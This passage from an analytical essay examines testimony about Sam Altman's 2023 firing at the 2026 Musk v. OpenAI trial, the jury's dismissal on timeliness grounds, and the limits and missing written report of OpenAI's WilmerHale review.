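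Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and has her own part in the firing to explain. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Toner said of Murati, "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow ..." Toner also said that Murati had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her staff how much she had influenced the decision.

Toner's testimony about Altman was more restrained than her podcast interview. She said there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She said the starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns.

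McCauley, also on video, listed "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. She was describing her own experience as a director when she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) gives the fuller version of the phrase "toxic culture", which McCauley and Toner had used in *The Economist*. McCauley said the board was "hearing about" this culture, in which other people were copying Altman's dishonesty, so the accusation seems to have rested at least partly on what employees told them.

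McCauley also said that after the firing the directors heard secondhand reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." If those reports were accurate, Altman was attacking the board more harshly in private than in anything he posted that week.

Both women lost their board seats over the decision and have their reputations to defend. OpenAI's lawyers also raised Toner's attitude to Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and that he remembered Toner as the most supportive. He did not know which side had approached the other first, and the talks ended quickly. Her interest in a merger has no bearing on whether Altman told the truth about the safety committee, though it might suggest that she preferred Anthropic's approach to AI.

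Altman testified on 12 May. Molo began by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman paused, then said, "I think so." He later said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Molo told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it.

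Altman would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He had similarly cited "real misunderstandings" in his November 2023 post, and neither time did he make clear what anyone had misunderstood. Molo also challenged Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he said he had no equity in OpenAI but did not mention an indirect interest through another company. Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate.

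Altman said he had been angry and hurt, and at first had not wanted to return. He said he changed his mind because he loved the mission, and was ready to "run back into the burning building" if the old board was replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me". He had the most to lose of all the witnesses, since Musk was asking the court to remove him from OpenAI's leadership. Musk also had an interest in the outcome because he owns a rival AI business, xAI, and his lawyers gained from making Altman look dishonest.

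### The verdict

The case ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on any of this. A nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quoted her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding. Musk vowed to appeal.

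The jurors did not reach the merits of Musk's case, which Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, described as the complaint that OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. If the case had gone further, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the court would have decided whether OpenAI's founders misused Musk's donations and broke their promises to him. Altman's win is therefore not a finding that he was honest with his directors. A loss would not have settled that question either, because although the jurors would have had to judge whether to believe Altman, nobody had asked them whether he misled the board in 2023.

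## What the WilmerHale review found and left unpublished

When Taylor and Summers answered the former directors in May 2024, they relied on the WilmerHale review, which they had commissioned and overseen as the special committee. The public knows the review's conclusions only from a six-paragraph summary that OpenAI released on 8 March 2024, in its announcement that Altman would rejoin the board.

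### How the review worked

In messages to staff on 29 November 2023, Altman and Taylor both promised a review of the firing. Altman wrote that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would oversee it. When Taylor announced the choice of law firm on 8 December, the committee was only himself and Summers. He did not explain D'Angelo's absence, but D'Angelo had voted for the dismissal and was an obvious witness.

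Taylor and Summers interviewed several firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin of WilmerHale, which companies regularly hire for internal investigations. The firm had just drawn criticism for coaching two university presidents before a congressional hearing. Simon Gaugush, a lawyer at another firm, said the OpenAI inquiry "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees, according to Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*. He was commenting on the inquiry's purpose at its start, before it had any findings.

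The committee asked WilmerHale to review the events around Altman and Brockman's removal from the board and Altman's firing as chief executive. Over three months, the lawyers conducted "dozens of interviews" and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They spoke to members of the prior board, its advisers and OpenAI executives. They looked into management and governance complaints that had already reached the directors, and into other issues they identified themselves.

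Taylor and Summers later wrote in *The Economist* that Toner and McCauley had both provided "ample input" to the review. The lawyers therefore heard the case against Altman from two directors who had voted to fire him, and they were free to look beyond it. OpenAI wrote that "many" employees had cooperated, but it did not publish a list of witnesses or say whether anyone had refused.

### What the lawyers concluded

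WilmerHale found that "a breakdown in trust between the prior Board and Mr. Altman" had led to the firing. Neither side disputes this, and Altman said much the same on the witness stand in 2026. The board's charge that Altman was not candid depends on what caused the breakdown. OpenAI's summary of the review left that out, as Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, published in Fortune the same day as the summary. The summary describes no incidents, so it doesn't show what the lawyers concluded about the ChatGPT launch, the Startup Fund or the alleged misstatement about McCauley.

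The lawyers also concluded that the 17 November announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". Its main rationale was that Altman had not been candid with the board, so WilmerHale was confirming that the directors dismissed him because they believed this. That is good evidence against the theory that the charge was a pretext, but it does not show that the charge was true.

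The finding is still uncomfortable for Altman, who would not concede at the trial that the board had fired him for lying. He could answer that a person can be "not consistently candid" without lying.

WilmerHale endorsed the announcement's account of the decision and the reasons for it. The directors had also claimed that the decision followed "a deliberative review process", but WilmerHale found that the prior board had acted on "an abridged timeframe", had given key stakeholders no advance notice, and had not made "a full inquiry" or given Altman an opportunity to address its concerns. These descriptions may both be accurate, since the directors could have deliberated for weeks without investigating. By Toner's account, they had been seriously discussing his removal since October.

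This is the best supported of the findings, because people on both sides have described the haste and secrecy, and Sutskever agreed under oath that the process was "rushed". Some trial witnesses accused the board of following bad legal advice, but Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* that experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Either way, the directors weakened their case on the facts, because they kept their plans from Altman and so never tested their evidence against his answers. They could have asked him what Jason Kwon had told him about the safety review, and then asked Kwon.

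WilmerHale judged the directors' motives fairly generously, finding that they had expected the dismissal to "mitigate internal management challenges" and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The reference to management fits Murati's testimony that her own criticism of Altman was about management, and it suggests that the directors were concerned about more than his candour.

WilmerHale's last finding was that the prior board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman and that "his conduct did not mandate removal". The second part rules out conduct so bad that dismissal was the only responsible choice. The first part is weaker than a finding that the directors had good reason to dismiss him, since boards can usually replace a chief executive whenever they lose confidence in one.

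The phrase "did not mandate removal" is compatible with Altman having been honest with the board and also with his having deceived it several times. Directors sometimes keep a chief executive who has misled them, because the matter was small or the alternative looked worse, so the phrase does not imply that WilmerHale found no lies. OpenAI did not disclose what standard the lawyers used, or whether they thought Altman had made false statements but judged them too minor to require his removal.

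### "Full confidence" and the word "cleared"

The strongest praise in the announcement came from OpenAI's directors. None of WilmerHale's published findings concerns who should lead the company. After hearing the findings, the special committee recommended that the full board endorse the 21 November decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. The committee and the board then expressed "full confidence" in the two men's leadership, and Taylor said, "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI."

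Until that day the full board was Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, so the committee's members were a majority of the board they advised. D'Angelo's agreement is more informative, because he had received the Sutskever memo and voted to dismiss Altman before joining the unanimous endorsement. He may have decided that the allegations were wrong, or he may have believed them and still thought OpenAI was better off with Altman, particularly after nine-tenths of the staff had threatened to leave.

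In the same announcement, OpenAI returned Altman to the board, three and a half months after he had accepted a deal that kept him off it. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann in the November text thread, according to GeekWire. Gerut reported that Brockman was rejoining the board too, but OpenAI announced only Altman's return.

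OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Both would address the kinds of complaints the prior board had heard, but companies often adopt such measures after a crisis regardless of what investigators find.

Several headlines were more favourable to Altman than the text. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) opens with a narrower claim than its title, that he was cleared of "any wrongdoing that would have mandated being fired". That is close to WilmerHale's wording, and the qualification after "wrongdoing" is essential. Gerut wrote that the review had found "that the board should not have fired Altman". The summary contains no such finding, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the finding that the directors acted within their discretion. In the legal press, Mealey's *WilmerHale Investigation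 Condones OpenAI’s Rehiring Of Altman As CEO* seems to attribute the board's expression of confidence to the investigation itself. OpenAI made that mistake easy by introducing the board's confidence with the phrase "based on the record developed by WilmerHale".

### Trust or safety

WilmerHale found that the board's decision to fire Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also ruled out the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and the company's statements to investors, customers or business partners as causes. Less than three months later, Toner appeared to contradict the review when she named inaccurate information about safety processes as one reason the directors had lost trust in Altman.

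The two accounts can both be right. Altman allegedly misreported the approval of three GPT-4 enhancements. A director could think all three were harmless and still stop believing what he told her, because she would be objecting to the false report. In WilmerHale's terms, that is a loss of trust. The lawyers also did not list statements to the board among the causes they ruled out, and the candour charge was about those statements.

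The distinction is less clear at OpenAI, however, than it would be at most companies. Toner said on the podcast that inaccurate information from Altman had made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well the safety processes were working. This was indirectly a worry about safety, because the directors could not supervise the safety of the products if they could not rely on the person describing the procedures. The board's first duty was to a mission of safe development, so this may have been the most serious kind of misinformation.

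WilmerHale's finding about "concerns regarding product safety" conflicts with Toner's account only if the phrase includes doubts about whether the board could oversee safety. The phrase more likely refers only to a belief that some particular product was dangerous, because that is the natural sense of "product safety" and because Toner's testimony concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, without blaming any one product.

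Taylor and Summers were less precise in *The Economist*, where they wrote that the findings rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" had "necessitated" replacing Altman. "Any kind" is much broader than "product safety or security", and "necessitated" changes the question from why the directors acted to whether they had to.

Nadella took a similar view at the trial. When Musk's lawyer asked him why none of the people he suggested for the new board had a background in safety, he replied that he did not think safety was the problem. He also testified that he never got a specific explanation for the firing beyond the charge that Altman had not been candid, so his opinion is weak evidence of what the directors were thinking.

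### How independent it was

The committee had a conflict of interest whichever law firm it hired. Taylor and Summers, whom Altman had helped choose, got their board seats through the deal that brought him back, and they were now deciding whether to endorse that deal. A finding that he had to go would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end.

Several facts count in the review's favor. The departing directors had insisted on an investigation and had agreed to the two men who ran it. Altman accepted one of them, Summers, only reluctantly. Neither Altman nor D'Angelo sat on the committee. According to OpenAI, the lawyers had the resources and authority they needed.

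The findings are some evidence of WilmerHale's independence, because a firm that wanted only to please Altman would hardly have vouched for the accuracy of the announcement that accused him. WilmerHale criticised the directors' haste but upheld their right to act. The published result is what one might expect from careful lawyers with mixed evidence, though it would also have suited a client who wanted to close the matter without fighting the former directors.

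### The missing report

OpenAI has not published any of the lawyers' reasoning, which would be the easiest way to judge the review. In late 2023, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* already called it "a key question" whether the firm would produce a written report. The article also quoted a lawyer's view that publicising an internal investigation's findings is generally not in a company's interest.

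In April 2026 the New Yorker reported, in an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, that OpenAI had released no written report, though many employees and executives had expected one. Farrow went further in The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, saying that the people responsible had "kept it out of writing" and confined the results to oral briefings. Tech Brew also summarised the New Yorker as finding that the WilmerHale investigation never produced a written report. If that is right, "the WilmerHale report", a phrase commentators still use, refers to a document that does not exist. OpenAI's own summary is consistent with this, since it describes WilmerHale briefing the committee "several times" and mentions no report.

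Farrow compared the review with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which ended in published reports of hundreds of pages. The comparison is a little unfair, since those were listed companies brought down by accounting fraud, and their shareholders had an obvious claim to the details. OpenAI was privately held, and nobody has accused Altman of anything similar. But Altman had told staff in November 2023 that the new directors' work, including the review, would let "everyone" be confident in the company's stability. A private briefing to two directors doesn't give other people much reason to be confident, even if it satisfies the directors.

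Farrow also asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received the oral briefing. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow that this was "simply a lie". Farrow thought Altman's claim was untrue but allowed that he might have been misinformed. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but directors who joined after the review, such as Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone and Adebayo Ogunlesi, could say whether they were briefed.

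Ordinary legal caution could explain the lack of a written report, since an opponent can demand one in court. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to give Musk documents about the firing. The same caution would also have kept any unflattering details about Altman out of a report. Farrow pointed out that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, investors could use section 220 of Delaware's corporate law to demand the underlying records.

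The trial did not reveal what the review had left unpublished. Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to exclude the review, arguing in part that OpenAI was choosing which privileged material to disclose. She mostly agreed in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 25 March 2026). Witnesses could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but defence witnesses could not say that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, because testing that claim would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She restricted evidence about decisions by two state attorneys general on OpenAI's restructuring for similar reasons, so she was not ruling on the quality of WilmerHale's work.

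She also saw no basis for admitting the five exhibits attached to Musk's motion: board resolutions, the press release, two sets of emails about media coverage, and a social media post by Murati. None of them is a report by WilmerHale. This is consistent with Farrow's account but does not prove it, since OpenAI could have withheld a report as privileged. The jurors later heard Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley testify against Altman's honesty, but the order barred OpenAI from responding with WilmerHale's finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal".
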